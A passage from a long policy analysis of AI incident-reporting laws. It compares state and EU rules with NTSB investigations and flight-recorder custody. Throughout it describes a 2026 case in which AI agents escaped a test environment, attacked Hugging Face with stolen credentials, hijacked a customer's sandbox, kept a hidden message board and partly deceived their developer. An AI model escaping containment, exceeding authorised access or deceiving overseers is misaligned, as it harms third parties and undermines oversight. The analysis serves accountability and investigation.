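| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 15 days; ten for a death; two for critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; two to 15 days under the Code |
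| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services* | Office in the Department of Financial Services* | Emergency management agency and attorney general* | National authority | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Records to keep | Blacked-out material, five years | Blacked-out material, five years | The same, plus audit reports for deployment plus five years | Automatic logs, at least six months | Documentation of incidents; five years under the Code |
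| Ban on altering the system | None | None | None | Yes, until the provider informs the authority | None |
| Duty to investigate | None | None | None | Yes | Root-cause analysis under the Code |

*The 24-hour notice goes to whichever authority suits the incident, such as the police.

### The July breach against the threshold

The break-in at Hugging Face was the first real test of California's law, and the law did not require a report on it. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

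Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had worked through the definition in July and reached a more tentative answer. Three of the four kinds of incident require more actual harm than the breach caused. The fourth, deception, has several parts. The agents might have deceived OpenAI, since they tried to pass its test with stolen information, but at that point nobody outside the company knew whether they had hidden their efforts. The test was meant to bring out hacking skills in a closed environment, so it probably did not count as one designed to provoke this behaviour. The last part, a materially higher catastrophic risk, was the hardest to satisfy because the breach had injured nobody and cost relatively little money.

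The state had already given its public answer when some of the missing evidence came out on 26 August, 16 days after Snow spoke. The new evidence would not necessarily have changed that answer, because the outside reviewers had found some attempts at deception but few aimed at people. Arnold and Llerena object that the process is circular, because officials need information to judge whether an incident meets the definition and are supposed to get that information from the report. Under all three laws, the developer makes the first judgement, using records that the state has not seen.

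The Office of Emergency Services defended the result, and a spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That's a fair point about routine break-ins, which would overwhelm a small office with paperwork, and the Frontier Model Forum makes a similar point about overly broad definitions. It is less convincing when an AI system escapes a test and attacks another company without being told to. The Forum would leave less severe incidents and near misses to voluntary sharing, which is how the public in California learned of this incident.

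Companies that disclose incidents voluntarily may also leave some out. Mission Local reported that Reuters had linked OpenAI in September to a May attack in which agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed the attack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

OpenAI notified the EU of the July breach, which it had reason to report there but not in California. The European rules may have been a better fit, since the Code of Practice treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable even without injuries or a billion dollars in damage.

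### Reports without evidence

A lower threshold would have got California its short report but would not have preserved any logs. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026), published by the legal site Lawfare, objects that state laws require developers to report incidents without specifying what investigation follows or what evidence they must keep. The texts of the laws support this. A developer could report on the fifteenth day, delete its logs on the sixteenth and comply fully with SB 53's reporting rules, although other laws might forbid the deletion if a lawsuit was coming.

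A preservation duty that begins with the report would help, but it would often start too late. The first message on the agents' hidden board dates from 12 May, and OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, ten weeks later. If OpenAI had deleted these records after 30 days, the default maximum for its business customers' abuse-monitoring logs, those from 12 May would have been gone by mid-June. OpenAI evidently kept some internal records for longer, since it could later date that first message. Another company might not have kept them, and no state law would have required it to.

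The remedy is a minimum retention period that applies whether or not anyone has noticed an incident. Six months, as in the EU's high-risk rules, would have covered the whole period from May to July, but those rules would not have applied to an internal hacking test even if they had been in force. Longer retention also keeps more of users' private conversations on servers where thieves or lawyers can get at them. A legislature could reduce that risk by starting with the developer's own tests, which contain little or no customer data and in this case produced the incident.

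A ban on altering the system can be reconciled with the industry's case. The EU's version restricts investigations and lifts as soon as the provider has informed the authority, which should ease any fear developers have that it would stop them from shutting out an intruder. A two-line notice on 19 July would have been enough to lift the ban. The ban would not have saved the contents of the machines that OpenAI wiped, so a legislature that wants to preserve such data would also have to require that it be copied first, except in emergencies.

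Arnold and Llerena list questions that the reports required by state law would leave unanswered, including how hard it was to escape the test environment, what OpenAI had told the agents to do, whether earlier incidents had given it warning, and how long detection took. OpenAI and its reviewers later answered some of these, but not every company will be so cooperative, and Arnold and Llerena point out that more open companies attract more scrutiny as a result. Mission Local reports that members of Congress who demanded key records from OpenAI got little.

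### Federal practice since October 2026

The federal government has asked AI companies for more disclosure but has left them in control of the records. A White House task force has demanded that companies disclose incidents immediately. The federal standards agency NIST, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, and the National Security Agency have offered voluntary practices for handling incidents. The proposed FRONTIER Act would add a federal reporting channel. Disclosure does not ensure that logs are preserved, because a company can report an incident within an hour and still lose the logs a month later.

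Voluntary federal guidance could still become binding, through state law, on developers that choose to follow it. All three state laws let officials designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. In California and New York, a developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and breaking that standard becomes a violation of state law.

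### Changing the duties without moving the records

Defenders of developer custody can accept nearly all of these criticisms, because a legislature can change statutory thresholds, deadlines and retention periods without moving the records. When Mission Local asked about the July breach, the California governor's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

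On 21 August, OpenAI itself called for California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). As Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, the company wants the law to cover models that are still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. These would include a model getting past another company's security and compromising its confidential information, which closely matches the July breach. The proposals that Constantin lists deal with scope, monitoring and security, and none would require a developer to keep its logs.

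New York may be able to require more of companies without a new statute. The New York State Senate text lets the new office consider further reporting requirements, including for information after a critical incident, so the office could ask for much fuller reports. Its power to order companies to retain raw logs is less certain, because the relevant clause refers to reporting and publication but not to retention.

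Arnold and Llerena give the most fully developed version of this reply. They would widen the reporting trigger to include unexpected events and security failures that reveal something new about the risks, even if nobody has been hurt. During an emergency, a company would send only a simple notice, then file a full report once the incident was over, which answers the industry's complaint about premature analysis. Reports would stay confidential where necessary. Officials could update the rules as they learned more and use investigative powers to obtain details that the reporting forms didn't cover.

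States might not pass such amendments. CSIS reports that California's legislators added mandatory third-party evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, and that New York dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition. Illinois did pass its audit rule. But a duty that exists only in state law may not last, because the White House wants a light federal law that would override state ones, and in December 2025 it ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

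Even a well-drafted retention rule leaves the developer as the only party that knows what the full record contained. The outside reviewers noticed the gap in their transcripts only because they could check them against a second source, the message board. A regulator that receives only a report, or files the company selects, has no second source. It would need the right to choose its own samples and question the staff who ran the searches. The investigative powers that Arnold and Llerena propose could include these rights, and they would make developer custody far safer. Using those powers would also require officials who can read the logs, whereas the state laws mostly assign their agencies to review short reports.

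## A public investigator leads and the company assists: the NTSB party system

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has the powers that the state AI agencies lack. Its investigators can decide which records to copy, take possession of them and question a company's staff. But it doesn't have enough experts. According to NTSB's *The Party System*, about 400 employees handle some 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus about 500 accidents in other kinds of transport. The board therefore borrows engineers from the companies involved. Each company joins as a "party" and gives technical help under the board's rules. The aim is to use the company's knowledge without letting it run the inquiry or tell the public about it.

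Crash investigators once depended on goodwill, much as OpenAI's outside reviewers did. *Federal Accident Investigations* (Rosa, 2018) describes how the Commerce Department, which began investigating crashes in 1926, had no power to compel testimony. It published a few full reports, stopped when the industry objected, and then argued that pilots would not talk if the public could read what they said. After a 1931 crash killed Knute Rockne, a famous football coach, officials had to retract a series of conflicting explanations. Three years later Congress gave investigators the power to compel evidence and required a public report on the probable cause of every fatal crash. It addressed the concern that pilots would not talk by barring the reports from use as evidence in court, rather than by keeping them secret. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar argument about candour today.

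### From notification to probable cause

After an air accident, the operator must notify the board and preserve the wreckage, the recorders and all related records until the board takes custody or releases them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the operator may move wreckage only to free people, prevent further damage or protect the public, and should photograph the original positions if it can. It must also keep its internal reports and memos about the accident until the board says otherwise. Under a similar duty in July 2026, OpenAI could have wiped its compromised machines to stop the agents, but would have had to copy them first if there was time.

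The board then decides how much investigation the accident needs, and an investigator-in-charge takes control. The board's investigators can enter the site and take possession of records, and a federal court can enforce their subpoenas. The board alone decides when and how anyone tests the evidence or extracts data from it. Its investigation takes priority over those of other federal agencies, except in some cases of suspected crime.

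The investigator-in-charge chooses the parties. An organisation qualifies if the accident involved its staff, activities or products and it can supply technical specialists. Where possible, the people it sends should have had no direct part in the accident. Only the Federal Aviation Administration, the air-safety regulator, has a right to join an aviation investigation.

Each company's representatives sign the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, promising to follow the board's directions and withhold nothing relevant. They also certify that they are not there to prepare for a lawsuit, and that their organisation will not later claim legal privilege over what it received through the investigation. Under the current rules, which FindLaw reproduces as of January 2025, a party that reviews its own procedures because of the accident must tell the investigator-in-charge and hand over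 the findings. The party can mark passages as privileged, but the board decides whether it needs to publish them.

The investigator-in-charge sorts the specialists into working groups, each led by a board employee and covering one aspect of the accident. A party joins only the groups for which it has expertise. Each group writes "field notes", a shared record of the facts, and every member checks and signs them before leaving the scene. A member who disagrees still signs, but writes the objection beside the disputed passage. The group's chair later turns the notes into a factual report. Members may comment on the report but cannot veto it.

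The parties thus agree on most of the facts before they argue about what the facts mean. OpenAI and Hugging Face each had part of the evidence in July 2026 and published separate timelines a month apart. A working group would have had to combine OpenAI's transcripts and Hugging Face's server logs in one set of notes and mark any disagreement.

The parties' formal role ends when fact-finding does. Each party may send the board its own proposed findings, probable cause and safety recommendations, with copies to the other parties, and these go into the public file. According to National Academies slides on the board's process, members of the public may also submit analyses. The board's staff then analyse the evidence without the parties. Board members debate the draft report at a public meeting, where no outsider may address them, and decide by majority vote. The finding of probable cause does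 not assign legal blame.

### Who stays out, and what parties may not say

Party representatives may not hold legal positions or represent claimants or insurers. The guidance attached to the party agreement also excludes journalists, most executives and nearly all outside consultants. Victims and their families cannot in practice become parties, because parties must provide technical staff whose expertise the investigation needs.

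Two sets of restrictions limit what parties can say. The regulation forbids parties to release information obtained during an investigation before the board does. This ban covers facts about the accident, evidence the board has collected and the status of the investigation. A party may share information with its own staff if they need it to fix a safety problem, but must tell the investigator-in-charge about any planned fix before carrying it out. Any other release, including to customers, needs the investigator's approval.

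The party agreement also bars parties from offering opinions or analysis of the accident to outsiders until the board adopts its final report, so a company can break the agreement by interpreting facts already public. A manufacturer that wants to warn the operators of its products must first submit a written draft and get permission to send it.

### Four enforcement cases

The NTSB revoked American Airlines' party status in an investigation because the airline downloaded flight data before handing over the recorders. On 29 December 2010, one of American's Boeing 757s ran off the end of a runway at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, without injuring anyone. The airline flew the recorders to Tulsa, where technicians downloaded the data before sending the recorders to the board in Washington. AIN's *NTSB Strips American Airlines of Party Status in Overrun Investigation* (2011) reported that the board removed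 the airline even though it found nothing missing or altered. The board still promised American any information it needed to correct safety problems. American called the download part of its normal safety investigation, according to FlightGlobal, and the board sought no further penalty.

An AI developer could not follow that rule strictly, because it has to read its logs to stop an incident. But it could make an untouched copy for the investigator before its staff start working on the data.

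The second case concerned public statements about a UPS cargo plane that crashed on approach to Birmingham, Alabama, in August 2013, killing both pilots. A year later the pilots' union issued a press release that blamed fatigue and called for stricter limits on cargo pilots' schedules. UPS replied on an aviation website that the schedule had met the regulations. The board revoked the party status of both the union and UPS about two weeks before its final meeting. ATC Network's *NTSB Revokes Party Status of a Union and an Airline* quotes the acting chairman, Christopher Hart, as saying, "It doesn't matter who started it." Hart explained that one party's biased account puts the others at a disadvantage and makes them less willing to cooperate.

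Board members had already discussed fatigue at a hearing on the crash, as Claims Journal (2014) reported, so it was hardly a secret by then. The removal came so late that it probably had little effect on the investigation, although the board said its report would record the breach. Both organisations were free to comment once the investigation ended.

Tesla's case shows that removal is a weak punishment. On 23 March 2018 a Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver, Walter Huang. Fortune's *The Tesla Autopilot Crash Investigation* (2018) dates the first public remarks from Tesla and the NTSB to 27 March. Tesla released crash data, and on 6 April the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, warned Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, by telephone. Musk said Tesla wanted to remain a party, but within days the company issued another statement. In its letter to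 Musk, the NTSB (2018) described that statement as incomplete, analytical and speculative about the cause. The NTSB revoked Tesla's party status on 11 April.

Tesla said that it had withdrawn. Korosec (2018), in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation*, reported that Tesla decided to leave after the board told the company of its plan to remove it, and that leaving freed Tesla to share information that could influence the public. Tesla remained a party to two other investigations, and the board still expected it to answer data requests, according to *Tesla banned from NTSB investigation of TeslaX fatal crash due to violations* (2018). In June 2026, the board was investigating a fatal Tesla crash in Texas.

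The board sanctioned Boeing differently. A panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 over Portland, Oregon, on 5 January 2024, and Boeing signed the party agreement two days later. In March, the board warned the company about its obligations. On 25 June, a senior vice president, Elizabeth Lund, told reporters about unpublished evidence and speculated about the cause. The NTSB (2024) wrote to Boeing that some of what she said was either inaccurate or unknown to its investigators. It also objected that Boeing had presented the inquiry as a search for the person responsible for the door plug work.

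Boeing kept its party status but lost access to the information the board was producing. The board said it would subpoena Boeing's witnesses for a hearing in August, where Boeing would not be allowed to question other participants. It also passed details to the Justice Department, which was already investigating Boeing, according to NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024).

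The Boeing sanction is the better model for an AI inquiry. Boeing lost the benefits of taking part but still had to follow the rules, whereas removing Tesla released it from its promise to stay silent. The board can subpoena evidence in either case. Fines are no substitute because the maximum civil penalty in the board's rules was $1,850 in 2022 and applied only to certain violations.

### Parties with lawsuits in mind

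The people who know most about a product often work for the company that will pay if the product is at fault. By 1999, concern about this conflict had led NTSB chairman Jim Hall to commission a study from RAND, Salon (1999) reported. *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) concluded that the party system works well in most circumstances but has "inherent conflicts of interest" that could damage an investigation's integrity, or appear to. A party that expects a lawsuit has reasons to steer investigators away from its own product. It can do so without lying, by answering only the questions it is asked and not mentioning relevant facts that investigators don't know to ask about.

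Selection can distort an inquiry even without that motive, as the gaps in OpenAI's first batches of transcripts showed. The agreement's ban on withholding information would help only if investigators could tell when something was missing.

NTSB's *Runway Overrun, American Airlines Flight 2253* (2012) included a manufacturing defect in a clutch in the probable cause of the Jackson Hole incident, along with the captain's failure to notice that the speedbrakes had not deployed. A blog post on air-crash law, *Integrity in Government?* (2016), therefore overstates the problem when it goes further than RAND and claims that manufacturers' influence is why the board virtually always blames pilots. The Jackson Hole case cannot rule out subtler influence, though, and the Congressional Research Service (2006) still reported concern about the board's reliance on experts with a stake in the outcome. Some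 critics wanted the board to use government laboratories and universities instead.

The board replies that the party system is the most effective way to investigate a major accident, and that the parties help only with gathering facts. It also excludes their lawyers and writes the analysis itself. Salon describes another defence, which is that the parties' competing interests balance one another. An airline has a strong incentive to point out what a manufacturer omits, and a pilots' union can do the same to the airline.

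This defence is weaker for AI. Hugging Face could have challenged OpenAI's account of the July breach because it had its own logs. But if a model deceives its developer during an internal test, other companies may have neither the evidence nor a reason to object. A board investigating such a case would need its own specialists, or independent ones, in the working groups. Universities could supply some, but only the developer's engineers know its internal systems.

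Excluding victims creates a different imbalance, because a manufacturer's engineers learn the facts as the working groups record them, while victims' families wait for the public file. Rosa, a Justice Department trial lawyer, writes that the board's backlog can delay lawsuits for long periods while both sides wait for data or wreckage, and argues for earlier access to factual material.

The NTSB justifies excluding claimants on the grounds that its investigations are meant to prevent accidents, not to settle claims, and that it excludes insurers' representatives too. It also lets outsiders submit their own analysis, but this right is limited for people who haven't seen the evidence. The board could also let claimants ask it to reconsider a finding when new evidence emerges in a lawsuit.

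For AI incidents, requiring parties to have technical expertise could also exclude useful witnesses. A user's phone may hold the only surviving copy of a harmful conversation. An investigator can collect that copy without making the user a party, but the user would then have no chance to correct the factual notes.

### OpenAI's statements under the comment rule

OpenAI was free to say what it liked about the July 2026 breach, subject to ordinary law. Under a rule like the NTSB's, OpenAI and Hugging Face, if both were parties, would have needed approval for most of what they published that summer. The regulation covers information that a party obtained during the investigation. A developer could not safely assume that this excludes logs it already had, because the board treated Tesla's release of crash data as a violation.

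| Statement in 2026 | Under the NTSB's rules | Under a rule suited to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face discloses the break-in, 16 July | Approval needed | Allow at once |
| OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials, 20 July | Allowed within the investigation if both are parties | Allow at once |
| OpenAI discloses its role, 21 July | Approval for facts; no analysis | Allow the basic facts, but not claims about the models' abilities |
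| Hugging Face publishes its timeline, late July | Approval for facts; no analysis | Allow details that help others defend themselves; delay conclusions about motive |
| OpenAI speaks at Black Hat, August | Approval for facts; no analysis | Allow security advice; delay the company's narrative |
| OpenAI calls for changes to SB 53, 21 August | No analysis of the breach | Allow |
| OpenAI publishes its technical report, 26 August | Goes to the investigators first | Publish with the other parties' submissions |

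The first row shows a problem that air investigators rarely face, since they usually know who built the crashed aircraft and who was flying it. Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it when it disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a worried customer, and sent its message about the stolen credentials on 20 July. A ban on Hugging Face's disclosure could have kept the two companies from comparing evidence. The restrictions should therefore begin only once investigators have identified the main parties.

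Notices to victims cannot wait for approval either. Making Hugging Face a party would let OpenAI share evidence with it, but would not cover the Modal customer whose sandbox the agents took over. That customer needed to know what had happened on its rented machine, whether or not it could help an investigation.

Security warnings are just as urgent. The agents escaped their test environment through an unpatched flaw, so the software's maker and its other users needed to hear about it before anyone else exploited it. Having the NTSB approve a draft first may work when an aircraft manufacturer writes to airlines, but it could delay a security warning by days when attackers need only hours. A developer should be able to send the warning immediately and copy it to the investigator. The warning would describe the flaw and how to fix it, without explaining why the agents were looking for one.

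The NTSB's regulation has no express exception for disclosures that other laws require, and an AI version would need one. A listed company may have to tell investors about an incident that could seriously affect its business. Developers also have to report some incidents to California and the EU, and privacy laws can require them to notify people whose data an intruder has taken. The exception should cover only what the law requires, so that a company can't use a filing to investors to publish its preferred explanation.

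Policy statements are harder to classify. The UPS pilots' union used its account of a crash to argue for a rule change, and the board removed the union from the investigation. OpenAI likewise called for amending SB 53 before finishing its own review of the breach. Barring such statements would keep companies out of a public debate about their own regulation while their critics could still speak. A better rule would let a developer argue for a new law but not support that argument with conclusions about the cause of the incident.

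The remaining claims concern cause, motive, blame and the power of the model. Defenders learned little from the phrase "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" in OpenAI's first disclosure. Hugging Face's account of the agents' motive is a better argument for delay. It was honest but probably wrong about most of the agents, judging by what the outside reviewers found in the transcripts.

A strict comment rule would also have seriously delayed public information about the July breach. The Jackson Hole report took almost 18 months, and at that pace a report on the breach would come out around the start of 2028. By the end of August 2026, the public had detailed accounts from both companies and 91 pages from the outside reviewers. The NTSB requires parties to hand over the findings of their internal reviews, so an investigator with the same rule could well have received the outside review and held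 back its publication. The NTSB reduces this problem by giving factual briefings and issuing urgent recommendations before an investigation ends. An AI investigator that asked companies to stay silent would have to publish facts at least as readily as the NTSB does, and the ban on comment should expire on a fixed date if the investigator's report is late.

Enforcement would be the weakest point. Companies agree not to comment publicly as a condition of joining an NTSB investigation, and a US law that forbade developers to discuss an incident would invite a challenge on free-speech grounds. Companies in aviation accept the condition because the board controls the wreckage and the recorders, so they would learn much less outside the investigation. An AI developer that has its own transcripts loses little by leaving. OpenAI would have missed the logs that Hugging Face recovered from the sandbox,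 but it could still have told most of the story. A rule against public comment would therefore do little unless the investigator could also obtain the developer's records without its consent.

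## Flight recorders and who may hold, read and publish them

After a serious air accident, investigators can take the main record of the flight without the airline's consent. Regulators require an airliner to carry two recorders and specify in advance what each must capture and how much it must keep. Other rules determine who may play the recordings, publish them or use them in court.

### What the recorders capture

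The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed, engine power and the positions of the controls. US rules list 88 of them for airliners built since August 2002, and the recorder must keep at least the last 25 hours. The cockpit voice recorder picks up radio calls and the sounds of the flight deck, which can help explain why the aircraft behaved as it did. FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) explains that investigators also listen for sounds other than speech, since engine noise can reveal engine speed and a click or a warning tone can show when an event happened.

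Both devices record in a loop, replacing the oldest data with new data. The first voice recorders, in 1966, kept 30 minutes, and the later US minimum was two hours. A recorder runs for as long as the aircraft has power. A bad crash usually cuts the power, which preserves the recording, but after a safe landing the recorder keeps running and overwrites it.

Investigators lost the audio of the Alaska Airlines flight whose door plug blew out over Portland on 5 January 2024 because the recorder was not stopped in time. The crew landed safely but did not pull the circuit breaker that stops the recorder, although the airline's manual required it. By the time maintenance staff pulled it, the recorder had overwritten the whole accident flight. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the surviving audio began about an hour and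 20 minutes after the plug came off. The captain and a flight attendant had repeatedly failed to reach each other over the interphone. Without the audio, the board could not work out why, so it could not say whether the remedy was better equipment, procedures or training.

The data recorder still held about 68 hours of measurements, including the accident flight. About 32 hours also survived on a third device, the quick access recorder, which airlines install for their own safety programmes. No US rule requires airlines to install one or requires it to be crash-proof. This one held the accident flight and the eight before it. Boeing's engineers used its acceleration readings to study how a plug with no bolts could have stayed on for about 150 flights before coming loose.

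### From two hours to 25

In July 2017, an Air Canada crew lined up to land on a taxiway in San Francisco and flew low over two waiting aircraft. The cockpit voice recorder overwrote the crew's conversation before the airline's managers learned how serious the event was. In October 2018, the NTSB asked for 25-hour voice recorders. By June 2025, overwriting had harmed more than 20 further investigations, including three in which the NTSB lists delayed notification.

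Europe has required 25-hour recorders on large new aircraft since January 2021. In May 2024, Congress passed a similar requirement for new airliners, effective May 2025. The FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, an August 2026 notice, reminds airlines that they must refit their existing fleets by 16 May 2030. The FAA's own rule, issued in February 2026, extends the requirement to smaller new aircraft in stages.

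The longer recorder adds at most about $5,200 to the price of each new aircraft, so cost does not explain the delay for those. Refitting every existing aircraft that carries a voice recorder would cost about $582 million for the equipment alone. Privacy was the more persistent objection, raised in 37 of the 114 submissions the FAA received. Pilots and their unions feared that employers, prosecutors or litigants would go through recordings of earlier flights unrelated to the accident, and that crews would talk less freely as a result.

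The FAA replied that its rules forbid it to use the recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences. But it returns a recorder to the owner or operator once an investigation ends, and it has no power over what the operator does with the audio. It advised pilots to take that concern to the airlines. Employers therefore remain free to listen, and longer recordings let them hear more of what pilots say.

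There is less evidence that pilots will stop talking if recordings are disclosed. The Flight Safety Foundation reported a Canadian civil case in which the judge found no evidence for the claim that disclosure would chill conversation in the cockpit. One ruling does not settle the question, and a court cannot examine remarks that pilots held back. AI companies make much the same argument about candour, which remains unproven in aviation despite the industry's long experience.

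### From the aircraft to the laboratory

Control of the recorders starts with the airline, which must preserve them for the NTSB under the eCFR's *Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records*. Another eCFR rule requires operators to keep recorded information for at least 60 days if an event serious enough for immediate notification ends the flight. These rules can preserve the audio only if someone stops the recorder before it erases the recording.

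The NTSB has pressed for this since 2002. Its latest recommendation would require airlines to add the step to checklists for both pilots and ground staff. Alaska made a similar change after the accident, making dispatchers and maintenance controllers partly responsible. Sharing the responsibility makes sense because a crew that has just handled an emergency is likely to forget to pull a circuit breaker.

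Investigators, usually from the NTSB, then take possession of the recorder, and the FAA gets the data through the NTSB. If the NTSB does not investigate, the FAA can take the recorder itself. The airline may not read the data first, so the NTSB removed American Airlines from the Jackson Hole investigation for downloading it early.

The next step is the read-out, the extraction and decoding of the data. Jordan's aviation regulator, CARC, considers the makers' standard replay equipment, which airlines use, inadequate for an investigation. A proper laboratory must be able to take apart a badly damaged recorder and play back its memory without the maker's copying device. Jordan has no such laboratory and asks other countries for help. CARC also stresses speed, because early results can help investigators find evidence at the crash site before it disappears.

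### What investigators may publish

Flight recorder data can become public within days of a crash. A cargo plane crashed in Miami on Sunday 6 September 2026, and by Wednesday investigators had released details from its flight data recorder (Rose, 2026, *Investigators release information from flight data recorder in Miami plane crash*). The details raised questions about the pilots' actions.

Voice recordings have much stronger protection. Section 1114 of title 49 of the U.S. Code bars the NTSB from publishing any part of a cockpit voice or video recording. But it requires the board to publish the parts of the transcript it judges relevant, either at its public hearing or when most of the other factual reports go into the public file. The public can then read the relevant words without hearing people in the last minutes of their lives. Similar rules cover recordings from trains, road vehicles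 and ships.

Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026) traces the ban to a 1988 Delta crash whose recorder captured the crew joking about flight attendants' dating habits shortly before take-off. The statute's history notes date its first version to 1982 and a rewritten one to 1990, so the crash probably led Congress to tighten an existing rule.

In May 2026 the ban failed in a way nobody had planned for. The NTSB was investigating the crash of a UPS cargo plane in Louisville, which had killed 15 people, and its staff could not identify a ringing sound on the voice recording. They published spectrograms, pictures of the frequencies in a sound. Scott Manley, an engineer with a YouTube channel, said online that people could probably turn the pictures back into audio. John McElhone, who runs a small turbine company and knew nothing about audio, did it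 with AI tools in about ten minutes. He kept the result to himself, but others posted theirs.

The board had obeyed the ban as it understood it, but an exhibit that looked like a technical illustration turned out to contain the recording. NTSB's *Docket Status* announced that the board had closed its public files for every investigation while it looked for a solution. When the board restored most of them, 41 were still under review.

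The rule for trade secrets is more flexible. The board can share them with other agencies, the responsible congressional committees, and courts that will keep them confidential. It can also publish them to protect health and safety, after giving the company notice and a chance to object, unless the delay would be dangerous. The company therefore cannot veto publication, whereas OpenAI could remove non-public material from the outside reviewers' report on the July breach.

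Section 1154 of the same title of the U.S. Code sets separate limits for lawsuits. Litigants need a judge's permission to get cockpit audio or unpublished parts of a transcript through discovery, the process by which they normally obtain evidence from each other. The judge must first review the material privately and find that the party requesting it cannot have a fair trial without it. The judge may release audio only if the available transcript is not enough. The recipient may use the material only in that case, and the court must seal it if it becomes evidence. The board's own accident reports cannot be used in damages suits.

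### The international rules

Most other countries work from Annex 13, *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), published by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation. Under Annex 13, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, whose only purpose is to prevent accidents. The countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built may each send a representative. A country that lost citizens has weaker rights. According to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, its experts may visit the scene, see the factual information that the lead country releases and receive the final report. A preliminary report is due within 30 days.

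The lead country must also arrange the read-out without delay. ICAO's *Delay in read out* restated this duty during the pandemic, when quarantine rules made it hard to carry recorders abroad. ICAO suggested that officials hand the recorders over at the airport and fly straight home.

Annex 13 uses a balancing test, whereas American law bans publishing the audio. IFALPA's *Use of flight recorders*, a position paper from the international pilots' federation, quotes the rule. A country may not release cockpit recordings or their transcripts for any purpose other than the investigation unless its designated authority decides that disclosure "outweighs the likely adverse domestic and international impact" on that investigation or later ones. ICAO added an appendix to help these authorities apply the test.

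The test is more adaptable than a fixed ban, but it depends on a law that requires a government body to apply it, and on that body applying it fairly. According to a presentation on SKYbrary (2020), an aviation safety site, worldwide implementation of laws against releasing cockpit recordings was 48.91% in October 2020. The test also has gaps. IFALPA's *Protection of all cockpit recordings* criticizes it for not clearly covering video from phones and personal cameras in the cockpit, which Annex 13 leaves to each country's discretion.

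### When the holder is a suspect

Annex 13 gives control to the country where the aircraft fell, even if that country's own forces may have brought it down. On 8 January 2020, Iranian air defences shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran denied this for three days before admitting it, but still led the investigation and held both recorders.

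Iran kept the recorders for more than six months. It initially refused to give them to Boeing or the Americans, and an official announced that they would go to Ukraine, then reversed himself. Iran lacked the equipment to read the damaged recorders and asked France and the United States to supply it. It later blamed the pandemic for part of the delay. In July 2020 it took the recorders to the French accident bureau, the BEA, near Paris. The BEA had one of the few laboratories that could do the work, and France was already part of the investigation because a French company had helped to make the engines. The aircraft was built in the United States, but Iran was unlikely to accept the Americans as hosts because they had killed an Iranian general five days before the crash.

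Experts from Ukraine, Canada and other countries attended the read-out. The recorders had kept running for 19 seconds after the first missile exploded, while the pilots were still trying to control the aircraft. This evidence was valuable, and using a trusted laboratory made it credible, but it could not explain why the missile crew had fired. That required radar data, radio messages and military orders, which Iran kept to itself. Iran's final report, in March 2021, blamed an operator who had mistaken the airliner for a threat. Canada and Ukraine rejected this account as inadequate.

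Kazakhstan handled a similar problem faster. On 25 December 2024, Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243 crashed near Aktau after trying to land at Grozny in Russia, killing 38 people. Suspicion soon fell on Russian air defences. Azerbaijan refused to let a Moscow-based aviation committee investigate, and Kazakhstan, which led the inquiry, sent the recorders to Brazil's accident investigation centre, CENIPA. The aircraft was an Embraer, built in Brazil, so Brazil had the technical knowledge and a formal role. It also had no stake in protecting Russia. CENIPA extracted the data in early January and gave it to Kazakhstan, which remained responsible for the analysis. In October 2025 Russia's president acknowledged that Russian missiles had exploded near the aircraft.

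Brazil was neutral on whether a missile was involved, but it would have been less neutral if investigators had suspected the aircraft's design. Investigators therefore have to consider who is under suspicion when they choose a laboratory. An AI company's records would raise the same difficulty, because many of the people best able to read them work for the developer or its competitors.

### Routine flight data

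Airlines also copy data from the quick access recorders of thousands of uneventful flights and search it for patterns, such as crews approaching one runway too fast. Staff remove the details that identify the crew before others see the results. Many US airlines contribute de-identified data to a shared national programme, so that an airline can learn whether others have the same problem. The FAA has promised not to use data from an approved programme to punish airlines or pilots, except for crimes and deliberate acts.

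This works because an analyst looking for a trend doesn't need to know who was flying, whereas an accident investigator has to reconstruct one particular flight. The NTSB may also withhold safety information that a company volunteers outside an accident investigation, if releasing it would discourage others from volunteering theirs. But such confidentiality can fail in court. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that a US magistrate found no legal privilege protecting an airline's database of voluntary safety reports. Removing names and dates early is more reliable than promising secrecy.

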